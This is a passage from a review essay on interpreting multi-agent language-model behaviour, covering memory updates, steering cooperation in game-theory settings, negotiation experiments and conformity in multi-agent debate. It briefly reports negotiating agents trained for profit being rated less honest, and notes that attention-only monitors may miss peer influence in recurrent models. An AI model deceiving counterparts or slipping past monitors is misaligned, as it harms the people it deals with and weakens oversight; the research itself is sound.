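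Researchers could use internal methods to test which retrieved memory caused a behaviour, although Pan and colleagues say these methods cannot identify it. The memories occupy known positions in the context, so a researcher could patch the activations at one memory's tokens, or stop later tokens from attending to them, and see whether the action changes. Attention may help researchers choose which memory to test first. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) tracks attention heads that specialise in retrieval and finds that masking the memory segments that receive the most attention from these heads hurts performance far more than masking the others. This can be true on average even if a harmless memory sometimes receives the most attention, as in the airline example.

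### What fixed weights can reveal about a changing store

The identical-weights argument also applies to a single agent over time: if it behaves differently in June than it did in March because its store has changed, its weights can't account for the difference. But the model usually did the rewriting. Writing Mₖ for the store after session k and eₖ for the new conversation, the update is

Mₖ₊₁ = U(θ, Mₖ, eₖ)

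The weights θ help determine what the model does with any given store and conversation. They might explain why the model tends to drop a word like "mild" when it shortens a note. A researcher also needs the sequence of conversations and earlier notes to explain why this user's note ended up as "loves very spicy food".

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, looked for the parts of Qwen3 models that carry out such updates. They separated three operations: writing a fact down, deciding whether to add, change or delete an entry, and reading entries to answer a question. In one example, the 0.6-billion-weight model replaced a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking, while the 8-billion-weight model kept the fact.

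They identified ten features for each operation and ablated them. In the smallest model, this clearly affected the decision to add, change or delete, but had no detectable effect on writing or reading. Effects on all three appeared at 4 billion weights. Mao and colleagues suggest that small models can choose what to do with a memory before they can reliably represent its content, which would explain the lost car. But the smallest model still answered 34% of questions correctly, so it must have used information that their method did not detect, perhaps through attention, which they held fixed.

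They also used the features to identify which operation had failed when an agent gave a wrong answer. This method was right 76.2% of the time, slightly more often than a language model that read the agent's logs (73.1%). Looking inside the model could not have helped with retrieval in these systems, because a separate search program chooses which entries the model sees.

Mao and colleagues studied single operations, and Dabas and colleagues studied memories that did not change. An experiment could connect the two by saving the memory store after every session and giving each version to the same model with the same request. If the shift along the direction for impatience grew with each version, it would show how successive rewrites were changing the model's response. Researchers could then examine the activations that produced the rewrite in the session where the shift jumped.

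A memory can also become wrong when neither the weights nor the store has changed. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) considers memories that were true when the agent stored them, such as the position of a button on a website that has since been redesigned. The system compares the result of an action with the results the last times the agent took it. If the results keep differing, it repeats the action to find out what is true now and replaces the old entries. When an agent can't repeat an action as a test, such as a refund agent cancelling a customer's flight, the system can instead stop retrieving the doubtful memory and wait for similar cases to come up.

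## Negotiation and cooperation in repeated games

Negotiation is one of the behaviours that Zhang, Feng and colleagues say rarely come from a language model alone. The customer who asks the refund agent for 10% and then for a travel voucher is negotiating, and the agent's best reply depends on what the customer will do next. Most attempts to explain such behaviour from the network's internals have used much simpler games, in which two players each choose between two moves.

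### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player decides whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, used these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
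| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a single round of this game, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect.

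Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had language models play 50 rounds against each other and measured how far their play was from an equilibrium:

d = √(sum of (observed frequency − equilibrium frequency)²)

The sum covers both moves of both players, and if a game has several equilibria, d is the distance to the nearest. If both players always cooperate, each of the four frequencies differs from its equilibrium value by 1, so d = √4 = 2, while d = 0 if both always defect. The measure ignores the order of moves, so a low value doesn't always mean good play. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins by matching the other's coin and the equilibrium is to choose at random, two pairs of models scored 0.00 by alternating in step, while the same player won all 50 rounds.

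In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B always cooperated with copies of themselves when they had to answer in one word (d = 2.00 in every run). Llama-3-8B cooperated in about one round in 50 (d = 0.04).

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the larger models' play a failure, which seems harsh. They judge it against the equilibrium of a single round, but when a game repeats with no known end, cooperating for as long as the other player does can also be an equilibrium if future rounds matter enough. The models were prompted to maximise their total payoff "over many rounds". Over 50 rounds, two models that always cooperate earn 150 points each, while two that always defect earn 50 each.

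The larger models also mostly stopped cooperating when they reasoned step by step before choosing. Llama-3-70B then almost always defected (d = 0.00), while the two Qwen models averaged 0.29 and 0.44, with large differences between runs. The results for one-word answers may therefore be a poor guide to agents that reason before they act.

### Inside Llama-3-8B

The logit lens applies a model's output calculation to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the network had stopped there. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used it on Llama-3-8B with 50 prompts in which both players had defected in every round so far, and compared only the probabilities of the two moves.

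Layers 0 to 23 favoured defection. The probability of cooperation then rose to a peak of 0.952 at layer 30, and the last layer lowered it to 0.393. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the late rise a cooperative override, which the last layer corrects. Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B also peaked late, both at 0.970, but ended at 0.821 and 0.589, which fits their cooperation in one-word answers. The version of Llama-3-8B without instruction training peaked near 0.99 and did not fall afterwards, so instruction training probably did not create the tendency to cooperate.

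They also mistakenly say that the final values rank the three models in the same order as their play with step-by-step reasoning. Llama-3-70B had the highest final probability of cooperation, but its d of 0.00 in that mode means it defected.

The early preference for defection is weak evidence that the model first computes the equilibrium. Training fits the output calculation to the final layer, so applying it to earlier layers may give misleading readings. The readings can also depend on superficial features of the prompt. When the moves had the neutral names Circle and Square, the shape of the curve depended on which name the prompt listed first.

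The prompts for this analysis also differed from those in the games. They lacked the chat template, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies. They also included an instruction to reason step by step, although the researchers measured the probabilities of the two moves before the model had written any reasoning. The analysis may therefore describe a somewhat different decision from the one the model made during play.

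### A direction without a place

To test whether they could control the choice, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos took a direction v, of length 1, from the average difference between layer-22 activations on contrasting prompts. At the last position in the prompt, they replaced whatever the activation contained along v with a fixed amount c:

h′ = h − (h · v)v + cv

As c increased from −30 to 30, the probability of cooperation rose at every step, from 0.000 to 0.925, and the model's text stayed fluent. But ablating the five attention heads that attended most to the opponent's past moves changed the probability by only 0.041. Ablating all 32 heads in layer 10 changed it by 0.220, so the ablation method was working.

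These results are compatible because the amount along v at layer 22 is the sum of what every earlier component has added to the residual stream:

h · v = h(0) · v + Σ (output of each component · v)

Suppose 200 heads and MLPs each add 0.1 along a direction, for a total of 20. Removing five of them leaves 19.5, which changes little, but an experimenter who sets the total directly can change the model's choice completely. A single direction then controls the behaviour, even though no small group of components produces the total. Similarly, a computation spread through the network produced the compact direction for calling a tool at layer 24 of Qwen3-8B.

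The evidence that cooperation works this way is incomplete. The five heads are a small fraction of the model's 1,024, and the researchers chose them because they attend to the opponent's moves. Heads that respond to the word "Cooperate" might matter more.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also recalculated the direction from three new sets of prompts. The results were nearly identical to one another but at right angles to the original, and setting c to 30 along them never raised cooperation above 0.51. Two of three random directions moved the choice almost as far as the original did. As c went from −30 to 30, cooperation fell from 0.79 to 0.11 along one and from 0.86 to 0.04 along the other. The original direction made cooperation rise, but this difference doesn't matter because the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. I therefore don't think the original direction passes the manipulation test.

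The direction may not represent cooperation either. In the Stag Hunt, two players get 4 points each if both hunt a stag. A player who hunts a hare gets 3 whatever the other player does, and a player who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Adding the "cooperative" direction made the model more likely to hunt the hare, which is the less cooperative choice.

### The words and the partner

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also changed the description of the game while keeping its structure. The table gives the share of rounds in which the first player cooperated, with both players using the same model and answering in one word:

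| Description of the game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the Prisoner's Dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral, with moves still called Cooperate and Defect | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Moves called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models cooperated steadily only when the actions were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect". In six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, they cooperated in 0–39% of rounds. The late rise in the logit lens also disappeared when the labels were neutral.

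Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that models fail to play the equilibrium because of a circuit triggered by words, not because they lack competence. Their own results contradict the claim about competence. In 48 random games with neutral labels, Qwen2.5-72B came within 0.1 of an equilibrium 42% of the time, and Llama-3-70B never did.

Llama-3-8B's behaviour is harder for the internal account to explain. Removing the game's name raised the model's cooperation rate from 2% to 51%, and to 100% when it always chose its most probable answer, but the logit lens curve barely changed, so it did not reveal what made the model switch from defecting to cooperating. This may be because the lens was applied to different prompts from those used during play. As it stands, the account fails the origin test because it does not distinguish cases of defection from cases of cooperation.

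Cooperation depended as much on the partner as on the wording. Any two of the larger models cooperated in all 50 rounds of the named game. When one of them played Llama-3-8B, d fell to between 0.07 and 0.09, so the larger model can have cooperated in only about three rounds on average. Llama-3-70B has the same weights in both pairings. Those weights explain why it responds to defection by defecting, but nobody could predict the collapse of cooperation from them without knowing which model it would play. Larger groups, where each agent may see only some of the others' moves, allow more possible outcomes.

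### Steering generosity and good faith

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered Qwen2.5-7B with persona vectors, directions in its activations that correspond to character traits. They found the vector for altruism by comparing the model's activations when it gave altruistic and non-altruistic answers to the same moral dilemmas. They then tested it in the Dictator Game, where one player divides $100 and the other has no say. The model gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with steering.

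Steering sometimes changed what the model wrote more than what it did. In a game about compensating someone for a loss, the strongest steering tripled another model's ratings of how altruistic the answers were, but raised the amount offered by only 50%. When a partner had previously betrayed the model's trust, steering towards forgiveness made its answers sound more forgiving, but the model sent the partner less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence gradually and sent around $30. A researcher who read only the text would have expected it to send more than it did without steering.

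Sun and Zhang also built vectors for what the model expects of others. These vectors changed its predictions of another player's generosity more than the vector for its own altruism did. The model therefore seems to represent its own generosity and the other player's at least partly separately. This matters for negotiation because a negotiator needs to distinguish its own aims from the other side's.

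*Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025) used sparse-autoencoder features instead. The models chose a fourth-round move in a Prisoner's Dilemma after each of the 64 possible three-round histories. Llama-3-8B defected 47% of the time after adding a feature that responds to phrases such as "good faith" and "bad faith", and 75% after subtracting it. Chojnacki reports the difference as a 28-point reduction, but the unsteered model defected about 70% of the time, so adding the feature reduced defection by about 23 points.

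The features' labels predicted their effects poorly. In Gemma-2B, a feature that responds to mentions of trust made almost no difference to the defection rate (47% when added, 50% when subtracted), whereas a feature for "sacrifice" moved it between 22% and 69%. Chojnacki tried 2,339 features on this model, so a few with fitting labels might have been among the strongest by chance.

None of these experiments passes the trajectory test, because in each the researchers scored one decision after a fixed history. A steered player might cooperate once and then return to defecting after its partner defects.

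### Bargaining over a car

Bargaining involves more than choosing between two moves, because a negotiator has to decide what to offer, what to ask for in return and when to accept. Each decision changes what the other side does next. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two agents running on Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The contract has ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each agent has private weights for the importance of these terms, and the researchers score the final contract for each side from 0 (the worst deal it could accept) to 1 (its ideal deal).

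In some negotiations, the prompt gave one agent a ranked list of the other's priorities and told it to demand something in return for whatever the other side needed badly. The agents understood the list. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of the beliefs that informed buyers expressed in their written reasoning were correct. One buyer noted before any offers that the seller wanted a high price, preferred to sell a sedan and liked annual servicing.

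Informed agents didn't get clearly better deals. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044, compared with negotiations where neither side had one. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain. DeepSeek-R1 gave a similar result, with the buyer gaining 0.070 and the seller losing 0.016.

To find out why, Cosentino and colleagues compared successive offers from the same agent. They measured how far each new offer moved towards what the agent believed the other side wanted, and whether it also improved the agent's own most important terms:

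concession = Σ max(0, believed direction × change in offer)

own gain = average of (own preferred direction × change in offer)

A seller who brings the delivery date forward because the buyer wants the car soon, and raises the price in the same offer, has a positive score for both concession and own gain. A seller who only brings the date forward makes a concession with no gain. On turns with a concession, own gain was mostly near zero or negative. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting anything back, so the list mainly helped them choose what to give away.

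The final price was strongly related to the first price that either side proposed and only weakly related to how much the two sides cared about price. This does not prove that opening offers cause the outcome, since a prompt or model that produces a high opening may also produce firmer bargaining later. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The most successful model also opened aggressively, then made measured concessions, and it got both the largest share of the gains and the most deals. A direct test would assign the first price at random and let the agents continue from there.

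Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix the problem through the scaffold, by requiring each agent to name a concession and a demand in return before every offer. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. Individual offers looked sensible but did not form a strategy. In one case, a buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in, and the seller then offered accessories in exchange for cutting the trade-in back to $5,000.

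### Knowing and using

An agent that describes the other side's priorities correctly but ignores them in its offers resembles a network whose activations contain information that the network doesn't use. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap between having information and using it by replacing one of the two negotiators with a program. The program has a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a bargaining stance. Because it follows fixed rules, the researchers could calculate near-optimal play against it.

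They tested models in three conditions. In the ordinary condition, the model had to infer the program's hidden traits from its offers and messages. In the others, the prompt gave it either the exact probabilities of the possible traits, based on the negotiation so far, or the true traits. The gap between ordinary and best play then splits into three parts, where U is the average payoff:

U(best) − U(ordinary) = [U(probabilities) − U(ordinary)] + [U(truth) − U(probabilities)] + [U(best) − U(truth)]

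Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities closed only 1% of the gap. It seems unlikely that the gain was small because the model had already inferred most of what the negotiation revealed, since the leading models' stated beliefs did not become more accurate over ten rounds. Telling it the true traits closed the whole gap, and it then did slightly better than the calculated best play, which is possible because that calculation is an approximation. Its main difficulty was therefore deciding what to do when it was uncertain. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, still had 98% of its gap left after being told the true traits, so "knows but doesn't use" describes it well but does not fit Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models may have different weaknesses.

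All 13 models in the study earned less when the program's messages contained real clues about its stance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led models to concede too much.

### Varying the model and the information

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, varied both the model and what each side knew. A buyer and a seller running on the same model haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each had a reservation price, the most the buyer would pay (b) or the least the seller would accept (s). They measured how the gains from a sale at price p were divided:

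seller's advantage = (2p − b − s) / (b − s)

If the buyer would pay up to $2 and the seller would accept $1, a price of $1.50 gives an even split and a score of 0. At $1.70, the score is 0.4. These are the averages when one side knew both reservation prices and the other knew only its own and a range for its opponent's:

| Model | Seller knows both | Buyer knows both |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.41 | +0.36 |
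| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.41 | +0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.33 | +0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.17 | +0.30 |

In all five models, the better-informed side got less than half of the gains, although game theory predicts that it will capture most of them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the less-informed side made an ambitious opening offer out of ignorance and the informed side moved towards it. This would fit the importance of first prices in the car negotiations.

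As with the voucher note, the information accounts for the change along each row, but the weights affect the size of that change, which ranges from about 0.5 to about 0.8 across models. Because each model bargained against itself, the table can't show whether the differences between models come from how they bargain when informed or when uninformed. Pairing each model with every other would separate these two effects.

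Miceli-Barone and colleagues also changed the weights of Qwen3-8B by training it to make as much money as possible. Training the buyer alone moved prices in its favour by about 45% of the available gains when only the buyer knew both sides' price limits. One trained seller got an average price above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer usually lost money. A judge model rated the trained agents less honest, by 0.35 points for buyers and up to 0.72 for sellers on a scale from 0 to 4.

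In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied 9,840 negotiations over more complex contracts and found that both the prompt and the model had large effects. The prompt told both agents how much each side would lose from delay. The experiment's factors explained some of the variation in how agents divided the gains, and these stated levels of patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation. This percentage depends on how widely the experimenters varied patience, so it doesn't mean that prompts matter nine times as much as models. The model's provider also made a clear difference. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen.

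### Looking for negotiation inside the network

No study has yet located the mechanism for negotiation inside a language model. Researchers have found directions in activations that influence single choices, such as whether to cooperate in the next round or how much money to give away. In the bargaining experiments, researchers followed whole negotiations but analysed offers, prompts and written reasoning instead of activations.

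*From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) is the closest attempt. It used a fast approximation of activation patching to find the layers that mattered most when a model made a counter-offer, and selected layers 2 and 4. It then tested steering at those layers in 515 simulated multi-turn negotiations, judging success by keywords in the seller's last message and by the final price. Both measures score the end of the conversation, as the trajectory test requires. But the steering vector was for making a counter-offer, which is one step in a negotiation, rather than for deciding how to use a series of offers.

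Training can put more of the negotiating skill into the weights. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), small models often conceded too much when they met resistance. After training, they held firm on their highest-priority issues and conceded on lower-priority ones. Researchers could use a crosscoder like the one Shportko and colleagues used for tool calls to compare the models before and after training and look for features behind this selectivity.

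The car negotiations would also suit an experiment on whether a model uses the information it has. A researcher could run two negotiations that differ only in whether price or delivery appears on the buyer's list as the seller's top priority, then copy the activations at that entry from one run into the other. If the buyer's reasoning changes but its next offer does not, the information is being lost between the reasoning and the offer. If the offer also changes, the researcher could let the negotiation continue to see whether the change persists after the seller replies and appears in the final contract.

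## Persuasion: how agents change their answers after reading one another

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again. Unlike negotiators, they all work towards the same goal, and developers hope they will correct one another's mistakes. An airline might have three copies of the refund agent debate a disputed claim, and trust a unanimous verdict more than one agent's opinion. But if two copies just adopted the third's answer, their agreement would be no further evidence that the answer was right.

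In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) traced the influence of a single message through the neural network of the agent reading it and on to the group's verdict. Their findings about model internals and group behaviour therefore concern the same models and the same set of questions.

### A debate and its control

The experiments use three open models: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In each debate, three copies of one model first answer alone. In each of three further rounds, every copy reads the latest responses, including its own, then answers again. The 2,400 questions cover knowledge and reasoning, moral and political values, and safety, such as whether to comply with a harmful request. The 700 questions without a reference answer can be used to measure influence but not accuracy.

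In the control, which Batra and colleagues call reflection, each agent answers the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' responses. The control is needed because models often change their answers even when they see no one else's. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave questions to five copies of GPT-4o and asked them to reconsider the ones on which they had disagreed. With no information about the others, the agents changed 37% of their answers. When they saw what the others had chosen, they switched 29.3% of the answers they had kept to a peer's answer. A study without such a control would count both kinds of change as influence.

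### When the new answer is fixed

To find out when agents settle on a new answer, Batra and colleagues took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, deleted the reasoning it had written, and forced it to answer at once. At that point the agent has read its peers but written nothing. The table shows how often the forced answer already matched the new answer that the agent went on to give:

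| Model | After reading peers | After reflecting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In many debate turns, then, the agent's written reasoning elaborates on an answer it would have given anyway, though someone reading the transcript would probably think the agent had reasoned its way there. But between a third and a half of the changes were not fixed at the start, and even when an early reading matches the final answer, the later reasoning might still have been able to change it. Some of the gap may also come from random sampling, because an agent reflecting alone sometimes changes its answer after an unlikely draw, which no earlier reading could predict.

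A further control on Qwen is hard to interpret. When the researchers inserted reasoning about an unrelated question before forcing the answer, the gap between debate and reflection shrank from 43.0 points to 4.6. They take this as evidence that the effect doesn't persist after arbitrary reasoning. But most of the shrinkage came from the reflection rate, which rose to 48.0%, while the debate rate fell only to 52.6%. The unrelated text may have made the agents less committed to their old answers in both conditions.

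### What in a message moves the reader

Let X be the agent's previous answer and Y the answer of a peer who disagrees. Batra and colleagues measured influence by the change in

m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

An increase of 1 in m multiplies the odds of Y against X by about 2.7. For Qwen, reading the peers' full responses raised m by 1.95, which multiplies the odds by about seven. The peers' final answers alone raised m by 0.59, and their reasoning without the final-answer line raised it by 1.31. Reasoning's share of these two effects combined was therefore 1.31 / (0.59 + 1.31), or 69%. For Gemma, it was 60%. The comparison somewhat favours reasoning, because an argument often reveals its conclusion even without the final-answer line.

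Bad arguments can also persuade agents. Hao and colleagues selected cases in which GPT-4o seemed susceptible. In those cases, it adopted a peer's wrong answer 64.4% of the time when it saw only the answer and 87.0% when the answer came with a plausible but mistaken argument. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate rose from 20.0% to 37.2%. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports that peers were less persuasive when they sounded sure. Across 23 models, a unanimous wrong group overturned 22.8% of correct answers to general-knowledge questions. This rose to 24.9% when the peers gave a one-line reason and fell to 18.6% when they claimed to be certain.

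The label on a message also affects its influence. Batra and colleagues swapped labels so that a peer's response appeared to be the reader's own earlier response, without changing its text. This moved m towards that response by 0.75 in Qwen, 1.09 in Llama and 1.30 in Gemma, whereas moving the response elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. They also described the peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record. Changing a poor record to a strong one shifted m by 0.56 to 1.91, depending on the model. Changing an ordinary person to a professor shifted it by 0.08 in Qwen, 0.01 in Llama and 0.79 in Gemma. In all three models, a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. A probe could still detect from Qwen's activations whether the peer was a professor, with an AUROC of 0.85, so Qwen represented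 this information even though it had little effect on m.

An agent's answer can depend on where in the prompt the scaffold pastes other agents' messages. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions that it answered correctly and confidently, along with responses from three other models that all argued for the same wrong answer. Llama switched to a wrong answer 76% of the time when these responses appeared in the user's message, and 98% of the time when they appeared as its own earlier messages or as a tool's output. When one of the three responses in the user's message argued for the right answer instead, the rate fell from 76% to 5%. An airline could therefore make its refund agents much easier or harder to sway without changing the model.

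### The route through the network

In most language models, later tokens can read a peer's message only through attention heads. Each head gives every earlier token a score and uses softmax to turn the scores into weights. Setting a token's score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so the head can't read that token. Batra and colleagues blocked the disagreeing peers' messages in this way, for all later tokens and in every attention layer, and calculated

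share removed = (m with message − m with message blocked) / (m with message − m with filler)

where filler is neutral text of the same length in place of the message. If m is 2.0 with the message, 0.4 with the message blocked and 0 with filler, then blocking has removed 1.6/2.0, or 80%, of the influence.

Blocking the message removed 132% of the peers' influence in Llama and 117% in Gemma, but only 80% in Qwen. Values above 100% mean that blocking the message moved the answer further back than replacing the message did. Batra and colleagues reasonably read these values as "all of the effect", but the overshoot also suggests that the remaining 20% in Qwen is a rough estimate. Blocking an equal amount of the agent's own earlier response increased the peers' influence in Qwen and Gemma, so hiding text does not by itself explain the result.

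When they blocked only the last position, where the model chooses its answer, they removed 20–30% of the influence. Most of it must therefore pass through the tokens between the message and the answer. In Llama, Kumarappan and Mujoo patched the last position by copying its activation from a run without peers into a run with them. At layers 10 to 12 this did nothing, because later layers could still get the peers' influence from the surrounding text. From layer 18 onwards it restored about 97% of the probability that the right answer had lost. In Batra and colleagues' experiments on the same model, patching the tokens that described the peer had almost no effect by layer 12, presumably because their information had already reached later tokens. The two studies used different prompts, but together they suggest that the message's influence moves to the tokens after it in the early layers, then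 to the last position at around layers 14 to 18.

The tendency to give in seems to come mainly from pretraining. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared four families of models with and without instruction training, and the versions without it gave in at least as often in 10 of 12 comparisons.

Qwen3.5-9B has a different design from the other two. Only 8 of its 32 layers use full attention. The other 24 are recurrent: as *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) explains, layers of this kind compress everything so far into a state of fixed size instead of looking back at individual tokens. Roughly,

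new state = decay × old state + what the current token writes

An attention mask cannot block this route. *Sightline* (2026) analyses a related type of recurrent layer and finds that a token can influence later output both by adding information to the state and by affecting how quickly older information fades. In principle, a peer's message could therefore sway an agent partly by making the agent's own earlier argument fade faster from the state.

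The recurrent layers are the obvious explanation for the remaining fifth of the message's influence on Qwen, but Batra and colleagues did not test them directly, and the three models differ in other ways. A direct test would remove the message's effect on the recurrent state and check whether the remaining influence disappears. Whatever the cause, a monitor that reads only attention would probably miss some influence in models like Qwen. All three models adopt their peers' answers, but an explanation of how this happens in Llama does not apply to Qwen.

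### What debate does to the group

Debate made the groups slightly more accurate than a simple vote on their first answers, and clearly more likely to agree on a wrong answer than groups that reflected alone. These are the changes in percentage points after three rounds:

| Model | Accuracy of the majority, compared with the first vote | Unanimous wrong answers, compared with reflection |
|---|---|---|
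| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 | +7.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 | +3.6 |

Llama's gain in accuracy could be due to chance, but its unanimous wrong answers rose from 11.8% of questions to 19.2%. When a group started with a two-to-one split and became unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer 73–83% of the time. This helps when the majority is right, but a vote would have given the same answer without a debate. Hao and colleagues found that debate did not improve the group's verdict. The majority was right on 77.35% of questions whether the agents had read one another's full reasoning or reflected alone, and the debate used 57% more tokens.

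Voting corrects errors only if the voters make different ones. Suppose that three refund agents each judge 80% of claims correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they are always right or wrong together, it is right 80% of the time, no more often than one agent. The correlation between two agents' correctness is

ρ = (share of claims both judge correctly − accuracy²) / (accuracy × (1 − accuracy))

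Independent agents would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of claims, so ρ = 0. If they are both right on 78%, then ρ = (0.78 − 0.64) / 0.16 = 0.875. The effective number of independent voters in a group of three is

n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2ρ) = 3 / 2.75 ≈ 1.09

This is the number of independent voters whose average would vary as much as the average of the three correlated ones.

Batra and colleagues calculated this number for questions on which the agents initially disagreed. After twelve rounds of debate, three agents were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters, which corresponds to a ρ of at least 0.9. Agents that reflected alone were equivalent to between 1.70 and 2.10. But selecting questions with initial disagreement makes the agents look more independent than they usually are. On all questions with a reference answer, the agents were equivalent to 1.07 independent voters after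 three rounds of debate and 1.27 to 1.62 after three rounds of reflection.

Most of the independence was therefore missing even without debate, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Different models also share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families labelled sentence pairs without communicating. Their average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 effective voters. So a low number of effective voters is not evidence of influence unless it is compared with a control such as reflection.

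No single agent's activations contain ρ. For example, the first of three refund agents might misjudge claims 9 and 10 out of ten. If the other two misjudge the same claims, the majority vote is no more accurate than one agent. If the second instead misjudges claims 1 and 2, and the third claims 3 and 4, the majority is right every time. Before the agents exchange messages, the first agent's activations are the same in both cases. Calculating ρ requires every agent's answers to many questions and the correct answers, which none of the agents has.

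Activations can still help explain why ρ rises during a debate, since they show how one agent's message changes another's answer. Batra and colleagues measured how blocking affects one answer at a time, so their account of the route has not passed the trajectory test. They could run whole debates in which agents can read their peers' final answers but not their reasoning, and measure how independent the agents remain.

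### Whether this counts as persuasion

Persuading people normally means changing their minds by giving them reasons. The timing result fits this meaning, since an agent could be persuaded by an argument while reading it. Other findings raise doubts about whether a persuader is necessary and whether the agent has changed its mind.

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six small models a question, inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked again. The models abandoned 79.4% of their correct answers when the lines were attributed to a panel of expert professors, and 66.5% when the lines had no speaker. They abandoned fewer (57.4%) when the lines were labelled as the views of numbered people, and only 10.3% when simply asked to double-check. Presenting the lines as the contents of a corrupted log had about the same effect as giving no speaker (67.7%),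 which suggests that the models weren't just attributing unlabelled lines to the user.

Much of what researchers have called conformity may therefore be a response to repeated text. The source still matters, however. In a separate test on two of the models, calling the lines an unrelated random string reduced the rate from 97.0% to 52.0%. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat an asserted answer as evidence and weight it by its source. This fits the strong effect of track records in Batra and colleagues' debates.

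In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested whether agents that give in to their peers still represent the basis of their original answer. Their questions require an intermediate fact that nobody mentions. To name the country where someone was born, for example, a model may first work out the city. After the agent had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer. Ni and Zou then used a refined version of the logit lens to look for the unmentioned fact in the agents that switched. Their score is how often the fact ranked among the 100 most likely tokens, minus how often an unrelated control did.

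| Model | Gave in | Score | Gave in, own earlier answer hidden | Score, own earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When their earlier answer was hidden, agents in all four models represented the fact behind the right answer while giving the wrong one. They must have worked the fact out again from the question, so they had not necessarily held on to their earlier view. Ni and Zou also caution that representing a fact is not the same as believing it. Adding the fact's direction to the activations restored the original answer in up to 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for a control fact. The difference was smaller in Qwen3.6-27B, and there was no effect in Gemma or Llama. This is some evidence that agents could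 still use the fact they had apparently abandoned, but only in the Qwen models.

A low score doesn't show that an agent was persuaded, either. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular answer whatever they believed, the score was close to zero in three of the four models, although those agents had no reason to change their minds.

Agents' private answers can also change more than their public statements. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), agents exposed to a persistent false claim often adopted it in their private answers while rarely endorsing it in the discussion. Batra and colleagues likewise found that Qwen's forced answers changed more often than its written ones on policy questions and moral dilemmas. Counting public changes of position can therefore overstate or understate how much a debate has influenced the agents.

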